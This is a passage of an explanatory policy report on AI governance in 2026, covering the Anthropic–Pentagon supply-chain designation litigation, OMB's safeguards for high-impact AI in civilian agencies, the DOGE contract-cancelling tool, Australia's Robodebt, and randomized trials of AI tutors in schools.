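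The two statutes differ in wording, since the older one refers to an adversary, so each court could be right about the statute before it, but they cannot both be right about why the government acted. Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when the talks broke down.

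Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. The restrictions had been in force for two years, and no one called them a security risk until after the dispute reached the newspapers. The dates don't show which conclusion is right, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a public criticism and a refusal to sign.

Other evidence supports both views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's, because Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic rejected the clause. Lin could cite the government's lawyers, who told her the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing would not have removed the risk. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic also looks more like punishment than protection, since it did not make military systems safer. A contract dispute probably started the conflict, but it does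 not explain how far the government went.

Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, noting that the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides had that appeal paused to wait for the D.C. Circuit. It is unclear whether the appeal has resumed.

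For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. But in April, while the Pentagon's designation was in effect, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency was starting to use it, according to news reports that Lin cited.

### What rival vendors agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had just accepted the any-lawful-use standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post.

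According to the excerpts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The company said it nevertheless had much the same red lines as Anthropic. But its wording on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the limit could shrink if the Pentagon revised its policy. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearances. After criticism, it added a term against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

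In a note to his staff, published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater." OpenAI had just won business at his company's expense, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. OpenAI's approach is better than his in one respect, because software that can detect and refuse a forbidden use does more than a promise that nobody outside the Pentagon can check. But the public cannot find out whether OpenAI's software can do that on classified systems, or whether the company would let it block a general's request.

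Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers' contracts stayed in place.

### How well a contract can replace a law

A contract has advantages over a statute. Amodei and Michael exchanged detailed drafts within weeks, while Congress can take years over a bill. The people drafting the terms knew how the model failed, and they could relax limits as the models improved. The Pentagon also employs many lawyers who take signed terms seriously, so even a promise the supplier cannot check might prevent some uses.

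But the public can see little of these contract terms. Most of what is publicly known about Anthropic's terms came out because the company sued, and OpenAI chose which parts of its agreement to publish. A member of Congress who wants to know what the military has promised about surveillance has to ask each vendor or the Pentagon.

The terms also depend on how much loss each side can withstand. Anthropic told Lin that the government's full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. But Anthropic could afford a long lawsuit and had a product the government badly wanted. A smaller company with one large military customer would probably have signed. Since the September ruling, any vendor that asks for a restriction also has to consider whether the Pentagon might call the request a supply-chain risk.

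The limits lasted only as long as the Pentagon needed Anthropic. By September 10 the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, its technology chief confirmed to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The next day, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon move too. As the Pentagon replaced the models, it also dropped Anthropic's two prohibitions, and no official had to defend that decision before Congress.

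As in the model of racing developers, a rule that applied to every vendor would remove the disadvantage of being careful alone. It would also meet the government's main objection, that a company should not decide these questions, because elected legislators would set the limit. That objection is a good reason for Congress to pass such a rule.

Supporters of the Pentagon can answer that Congress has regulated surveillance and weapons for decades and has had the chance to ban particular uses, so officers may reasonably treat any use it has not banned as permitted. But Congress could hardly have considered uses that were impractical until a few years ago, so the lack of a ban on them is weak evidence of what voters want.

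Some legislators have tried to set limits by law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon, and from letting an autonomous weapon kill without human authorization. The bill would apply both of Anthropic's restrictions to every vendor. Senator Kelly's provision in the annual defense bill, on human authority over lethal force, covers only the weapons restriction. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

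A statute would still need someone to enforce it. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and a court could not either unless someone brought a case. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the logs of classified systems, but the record on civilian-harm rules suggests they would also need the power to act on what they found.

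## Automated decisions in US civilian agencies

Civilian agencies use AI to help decide who gets a government benefit, whom federal agents investigate and how a veterans' hospital treats a patient. Their main rule on AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It is more specific than the Pentagon's ethical principles, since it lists safeguards, sets a deadline for them and requires agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacks them.

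### High-impact AI and its safeguards

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that seriously affects matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who thinks one of these uses doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A system can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

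For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. If a vendor won't share its model, the agency can send it questions and check the answers.
- Write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
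- Monitor the system for errors and harm once it is in use.
- Train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate."
- Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding that the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and review the waiver every year.

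M-25-21 only partly meets the definition of a binding standard. Agencies have to obey it, and OMB is an outside authority with real influence over them. But the chief AI officer, who does most of the checking, works for the agency and has duties that include promoting AI. The only stated consequence of failure is that the agency must stop using the system, and OMB cannot fine an agency that keeps using it. Someone harmed by an untested system cannot sue under the memo, because OMB wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public." As with Trump's executive orders, that person would have to rely on another law or the agency's ordinary appeals process.

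### Which systems count

Civilian agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Total uses rose 69% from 2024 according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), and 105% according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which started from a lower 2024 figure. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count went from 18 to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

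The share of high-impact uses varies enormously between agencies, according to the counts in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*:

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
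| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |

Two high-impact uses is a surprisingly low number for Health and Human Services. An agency that funds research will naturally have fewer such uses than one that runs hospitals, but the department also oversees public health insurance and the care of vulnerable children.

The words "principal basis" explain some of these differences. Agencies ruled that 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact were not, and many said this was because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow." She matched about 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement, such as a tool for sorting threats reported to FBI field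 offices. However, most of the uses with a risk label in 2024 kept one, and eight gained one.

The test is hard to apply because AI usually informs a person's decision instead of replacing the person. If software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, even though the manager chooses whom to hire. In August 2026 the government's personnel office nevertheless advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

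The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed a specialized AI note-taking tool as high-impact, which triggered testing and oversight, but did not do the same for two general-purpose chatbots with similar functions. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined the chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which clinicians used to draft notes and summarize patients' care. The department's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results.

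Unlike a search engine, the chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can help write notes in patients' records. The VA's Office of Inspector General found that the department had no way to label or trace these notes, so it could not easily tell whether a chatbot's mistakes were harming patients. The inspectors did not report any injuries to patients. They recommended that the department evaluate the chatbots as high-impact, and its under secretary for health agreed.

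### Who met the deadline

No official total shows how many of the 445 uses met the April 2026 deadline. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies and got very different answers:

- The Labor Department said it had put every safeguard in place and had paused or dropped any use that fell short. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
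- The VA filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to development.
- NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own list showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
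- The Energy Department relabeled two deployed Copilot tools as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services did not reply and had posted no updated lists.

Of the agencies that did not reply, Justice and Homeland Security matter most because together they reported 169 high-impact uses. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identities against a database. Before the deadline, an outside analysis found that none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required steps, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. A long government shutdown had slowed Homeland Security's work, but agencies had been preparing for similar rules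 since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued the memo that M-25-21 replaced.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics counted all 445 high-impact uses, including those not yet running. Agencies reported that they had finished testing 45 of them and had an established appeal process for only 16. They left these fields blank for about seven in ten uses, so the public cannot tell whether the work was done.

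Waivers were rare. FedScoop's survey of the deadline identified one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers when they can relabel a system, because a waiver requires a finding about risk or critical operations and an annual review. Waivers could become more common at Homeland Security. Its revised policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy.

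The lists are also incomplete. GAO found 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025, but 65 were sensitive or research projects that the IRS did not have to publish. GAO also found AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing even from the internal list. In a separate review, GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses.

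Agencies also need people to carry out the safeguards. One research unit at the tax agency told the auditors that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A reviewer with too many cases is likely to approve whatever the software suggests, and the agency can still record that a person reviewed each case.

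Buying AI from a vendor adds another difficulty. Contractors had worked on 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies recorded how they were developed. A companion memo requires contracts for high-impact AI to comply with M-25-21's safeguards and let the agency monitor the system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, added its own AI contract clause around the start of October 2026. Some people who had commented on the draft were relieved to have it but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

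### The tool that marked veterans' contracts

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a group President Trump set up to cut federal spending, used AI to look for Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts to cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, had written the first version of the code on his second day on the job.

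His program instructed a general-purpose language model to label each contract "munchable" or not. The model was supposed to protect contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and mark as munchable those that were several steps removed from care or that the department's own staff could easily do. But the program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. Government contracts often open with standard forms, so the excerpt might not describe what the contractor actually did. The program also gave the model no information about the department's staff, which it needed to judge what work they could take over.

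The program marked more than 2,000 contracts. It estimated that more than a thousand contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before ending them. It is unclear how many cancellations resulted from the program's recommendations, since officials could have had other reasons for ending a contract.

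Lavingia said that mistakes were made and that he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its output. But a list of 2,000 contracts influences the people who review it, because they have to defend the contracts on it and can ignore the rest. A useful contract is therefore at risk if a model misreads its first few pages.

M-25-21 might not have helped even if OMB had issued it in time, because reviewing contracts isn't one of the presumed high-impact uses and the department could have argued that its staff, not the model, made the decisions. Brookings noted that the government's inventories do not account for AI deployed through DOGE. A small test would still have exposed the problem. An employee who sorted the results by value would have seen a thousand identical figures within minutes, and comparing the results with 100 contracts read in full would have taken perhaps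 two or three weeks.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government acts on automated results across a whole benefits system. The scheme used a fixed formula and no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the incomes people had reported while on benefits with annual figures from the tax office, and asked recipients to explain any mismatch. When someone did not reply or could no longer find old payslips, the system often divided the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

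Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so this method was wrong for anyone with irregular work. For example, someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and draws benefits for the other 13, earns A$26,000 over the year. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person correctly reported earning nothing.

Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. These rules are invented but resemble the real ones. The person is entitled to the full A$600 with no earnings, but would be entitled to only A$200 with earnings of A$1,000. The formula therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

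Staff had previously investigated mismatches by hand, often asking employers for records. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and left recipients to disprove the debts. Some won their appeals. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court or stop the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

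The court later said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund that money and drop the remaining claims. It also paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland who led a Royal Commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. Her inquiry heard evidence of suicides among people who had received debt notices. She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal ministers approved omitted this advice. She referred some of those involved for possible civil or criminal action. She made 57 recommendations, including that the government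 publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them. The commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

M-25-21 would probably not have covered a similar system in the United States. OMB's definition of AI excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules," and an averaging formula fits that description. If an agency did the same job with machine learning, OMB would presume the system to be high-impact, even though a false debt notice would be no different for the person receiving it.

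### Faster decisions and the price of checking

Slow decisions also harm people. GAO reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability benefits appeal. Faster decisions would have given some of them money for rent and treatment in their last months.

The Social Security Administration has used a statistical model to shorten some of these waits since the 2000s. The model identifies new disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have good medical evidence, and staff decide those first. In an early trial in New England, staff decided the selected claims in 11 days on average, compared with around three months for an ordinary claim. This comparison overstates the model's effect, because easy claims would have been quicker anyway. The design is fairly safe because any strong claim the model misses stays in the normal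 queue, and the model cannot reject anyone.

In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot for office work, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But a smaller evaluation at Britain's trade department found no solid evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity. American agencies often have even less evidence of benefits. GAO found that more than a quarter of the IRS's AI uses came with no information on how they would benefit the agency. The impact assessment in M-25-21 requires agencies to state and support the expected benefit, which would help supporters of AI as well as critics.

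Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has complained that buying and security procedures often leave agencies with outdated technology. The Brookings study also named procurement as an obstacle, along with funding, a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture and low public trust. As at the Pentagon, dropping the safeguards would not shorten the budget process and might increase public distrust.

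Testing takes time, although no agency appears to have published how much. If a tool could decide 5,000 simple claims a month, each 80 days sooner, a six-week test would make 7,500 people wait 80 days longer. An agency could avoid much of this delay by starting with a limited pilot, which M-25-21 already allows, and having staff check the results as they arrive. At the deadline, the VA withdrew four high-impact systems and kept 90 running, which suggests that the requirements need not shut down much useful AI.

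The Australian government could have found Robodebt's flaw in a few weeks, before sending any letters. It already held thousands of old cases in which staff had obtained real payslips, and running the formula on a few hundred of them would have shown that it calculated false debts for people with irregular work.

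## AI in schools

The budget office's safeguards bind federal agencies, but not the roughly 13,000 districts that run American public schools. Federal policy mostly encourages and funds the use of AI in those schools. But the evidence on safeguards is better for schools than for targeting or benefits, because researchers have tested AI tutors in randomized trials, including one that compared the same model with and without a safeguard.

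### Federal encouragement

The executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), which President Trump signed on April 23, created a White House task force, called for a national AI competition for students and teachers, and gave the secretary of education 90 days to explain how schools could spend existing federal grants on AI. It also directed her to favor AI in grants for training teachers. The order asks for research on AI in education but does not require schools or vendors to test products before students use them.

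In June 2025 the White House announced that more than 60 organizations had pledged to provide schools with money, materials, tools, training or technical help over four years. By September the White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) listed about 200 organizations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Roblox. Each signer decides what to give. For example, NVIDIA promised $25 million for AI education programs, while Anthropic promised $1 million over three years for a cybersecurity program. The pledge sets no safety or effectiveness requirements for donated products.

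The spending guidance, a July 22, 2025 letter to schools, allows federal grants to pay for AI-based teaching materials, AI-assisted tutoring, and college and career advice, according to Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025). K-12 Dive reported that the letter also lists principles for responsible use, including that educators should lead AI projects and that the projects must comply with federal privacy law.

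In April 2026 the department went further and made AI an official priority for its competitive grants. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stressed that this is not a regulation, a mandate or a new program. The priority can still determine who gets money, because the secretary can give extra points to applications that promote AI, or consider only those applications.

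More than 300 parties commented on the draft of the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026). Some wanted mandatory tests for bias, parental consent, or disclosure of how vendors handle student data, and one argued that the department had no right to give children technology that nobody had diligently tested. In the final document, officials replied that they were not giving students any AI directly. They thought states and districts were better placed to decide how to keep students safe, so the department "declines to enact requirements at the federal level." They left open whether any particular grant would require evidence that a product works.

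Officials justify the push partly with the Action Plan's argument about competition, and the executive order adds that early exposure to AI will prepare students for work. But teaching students about AI differs from using it to teach them other subjects. A school can run a good course on how language models work without buying a chatbot to teach algebra.

One argument for AI in schools is that it makes tutoring cheaper. One-to-one tutoring is among the most effective forms of teaching, but an intensive program can cost a district more than $1,000 per student a year. Richer families buy tutoring privately. An AI tutor costs far less and is available at ten in the evening, so even a mediocre one might help a student who would otherwise have nobody to ask.

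### What a school has to check

An American school buying an AI product mainly has to consider privacy law. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires parents' consent before a school discloses a student's records, with an exception for a vendor that does the school's work under the school's control. A school that breaks the law can lose its federal funding, but the Department of Education has apparently never imposed that penalty. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under the act.

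The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act has more force. It requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, though a school can consent on parents' behalf if the vendor uses the data only for education. The Federal Trade Commission can seek fines. In 2023 it won a $6 million penalty against Edmodo, a classroom platform, but suspended the payment because the company could not afford it.

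Neither law requires anyone to check whether a product teaches well or gives children dangerous advice, and no other federal law requires such checks for AI products in general. Some federal money for struggling schools can go only to programs with research behind them, but this restriction doesn't apply to a district's own money.

Most states have their own student privacy laws, and some require a written data agreement with each vendor. More than 30 state education departments had published guidance on AI by the end of 2025, nearly all of it advisory. Tennessee and Ohio ordered every district to adopt an AI policy, with a deadline of July 1, 2026 in Ohio. A district could satisfy either law without testing anything. There seems to be no reliable national count for 2026 of the states or districts that require safety or effectiveness tests. Half of American schools have no AI policy, according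 to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026).

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed, made by the start-up AllHere, under a contract worth up to $6 million. Within about three months the company had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. A former employee alleged that the software had handled student data in ways that broke the district's rules. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. Most districts have fewer lawyers and engineers than Los Angeles, so they would probably have found it even harder to spot the problems beforehand.

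### The plain chatbot and the guarded tutor

The most useful experiment for judging a safeguard took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with math, including two AI tutors that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which PNAS published in 2025.

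About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's math. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practice with textbooks and notes, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, or a guarded tutor, and kept the rest of each session the same. Graders from outside the school marked the work.

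| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with textbooks, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced with textbooks.

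The two tutors had the same chat window and differed only in their hidden instructions. The guarded tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes, and teachers' advice on responding to them. They also required the model to ask for the student's work before helping, start with small hints, and never reveal the full solution.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that the plain chatbot did harm because students copied its answers. In their messages, students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer, while those with the guarded tutor increasingly tried a step themselves or asked for an explanation. The chatbot's mistakes seem a less likely cause. GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to a practice problem, but students did no worse on an exam question when the chatbot was more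 prone to faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school math, which probably makes copying from them even more tempting.

Students who used the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A school that relied on student feedback would have been satisfied with both products.

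The experiment is direct evidence that a design requirement can keep a benefit of AI and reduce a harm. The same model lowered exam scores under one set of instructions and had almost no effect on them under another. However, students with the guarded tutor practiced better without learning more, since they did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. The trial covered only one school and one subject, and it cannot show exactly how much each of the guarded tutor's two changes contributed. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding the answer from students mattered more than supplying the tutor with the correct solution.

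### What other trials found

Later trials suggest that a well-designed AI tutor can work better than ordinary study. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in England of Medly, an AI platform that sets and marks science exam questions. Of the 929 students aged about 13 to 15 who started, half were given Medly for around 30 minutes a week and half revised on their own. After four weeks, the Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. But 31% of the students never took the final test, with more dropouts in the comparison group, which could have distorted the result.

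A longer trial in Taipei, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed 770 students at ten high schools through a five-month programming course. All the students had a chatbot designed to hold back answers until they had made a real effort. For half of them, software also chose the difficulty of the next problem, based partly on their conversations with the chatbot. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The result is good evidence for adapting the problems, but it doesn't show what the chatbot added, because every student had it.

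AI tutoring can also match human tutoring in some settings. *StudentBench* (2026) found that the two produced equivalent gains (within a quarter of a standard deviation) on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. This may not hold in schools, because people preparing for graduate school are probably more motivated than most 14-year-olds.

Two other trials kept a human tutor in charge of what the student saw:

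- The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, studied 165 students at five British secondary schools. Tutors checked every message that Google's model drafted and approved 76% with almost no changes. They found no harmful messages and only five factual errors among 3,617. Students then got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% with a human tutor alone, but the plausible range for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points.
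- Stanford researchers tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies that a human tutor can use or ignore, with about 900 tutors and 1,800 students. It made students 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. It cost about $20 per tutor a year.

The evidence on general-purpose chatbots is less consistent. In a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, secondary students practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-guided after-school sessions for six weeks. The students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than a randomly chosen comparison group on a test of English, AI and digital skills. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the chatbot may account for only part of the gain. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary AI tools helped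 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar topic. A week later, the gain remained among students who had used AI as a tutor but had faded among those who had let it write their essays.

The largest study of everyday use is much more worrying. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) analysed up to 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. About four in five users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that AI was probably doing it for them. Exam scores fell little among users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

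The students chose whether and when to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates. Some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. The estimated loss is also strikingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations in average monthly scores, although the researchers estimate about half that using the more common measure, which treats each subject separately. The study therefore cannot establish how much harm AI causes, but it suggests that the copying seen in Turkey also happens outside experiments.

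### Use, training and trust

AI is common in American schools, but survey estimates of its use vary. Brenan (2026) reported in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* that 59% of educators used AI last year, and that 64% of those users said it freed time for the most important parts of their job. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 85% of teachers used it in the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The difference probably comes from how the pollsters asked, since Langreo (2026) found in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that use had held steady over the past year.

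Training and rules have not kept pace with AI use in schools. Only about half of the teachers in the Center for Democracy & Technology survey had received any training or information about AI from their school. A partnership between a teachers' union and major AI developers aims to train 400,000 teachers, according to *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026). The developers have an interest in what those teachers learn. Constantin reported that four in five American students use AI for schoolwork, while only 6% of teachers call their school's AI policy clear. In England, just 2% of schools have a formal AI strategy, according to *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* (Hale, 2026).

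Many teachers who like the time AI saves them are uneasy about what it does to students. *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026) reports an NPR/Ipsos poll in which a majority of teachers worried that AI makes it harder for students to learn to think for themselves. In Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey that IBM paid for, educators' main concerns about teaching AI were dependency and cheating. Only 20% of the parents surveyed said they had clear guidance on how their children's schools teach AI.

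Concern about cheating is not evidence of how much cheating AI causes. Stanford researchers who had surveyed high-school students for years found that about as many admitted to cheating in 2023 as before ChatGPT came out. That finding is now old, and some students may not count a chatbot's help as cheating.

Surveys are similarly weak evidence of how AI affects privacy. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's data, 28% of teachers who used AI for many tasks said their school had suffered a large data breach, compared with 18% of those who used it little or not at all. AI tools might have caused some of those breaches, but schools that use a lot of AI probably also keep more data online, where it can be stolen without AI being involved. In December 2024, for example, a thief used a stolen password to take tens of millions of student records from the software company PowerSchool. The survey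 also misses breaches that teachers never heard about.

Estonia has tried to combine student access to commercial AI models with teacher training across the whole country. Its AI Leap program, which the government runs with private partners, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, with plans to add vocational schools a year later. This is still fast adoption, since the program began long before anyone had good evidence on the long-term effects. Because it reached most of the country's upper secondary schools at once, researchers will also find it hard to estimate how those students would have done without it.

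### Waiting for evidence, and relying on teachers

Supporters of fast adoption can reply that if most students already use AI for schoolwork, a school that waits for a proven tutor may leave them with plain chatbots at home, the kind of tool that lowered exam scores in Turkey. A student with no tutor and an overworked teacher may also gain more from a decent product now than from an excellent one in three years. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that a product may have changed by the time a large trial of it ends.

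But a test need not take years. Their own trial lasted four weeks in ordinary schools, and half the students had the AI tutor from the start. A district that ran a similar trial would delay the product by a month for the other half. Most districts are too small to run a convincing trial alone, but a state or a group of districts could run one and share the results. A weakness of the federal department's preference for local decisions is that hundreds of districts may each have to judge the same product with very little evidence.

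Another reply is that teachers can supply the guardrails themselves. Expert human help worked well alongside AI in the British and Stanford trials, but a tutor controlled each message, which a teacher with 25 students cannot do. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and another staff member were in the room to keep students off other websites, and the students with the plain chatbot still copied its answers.

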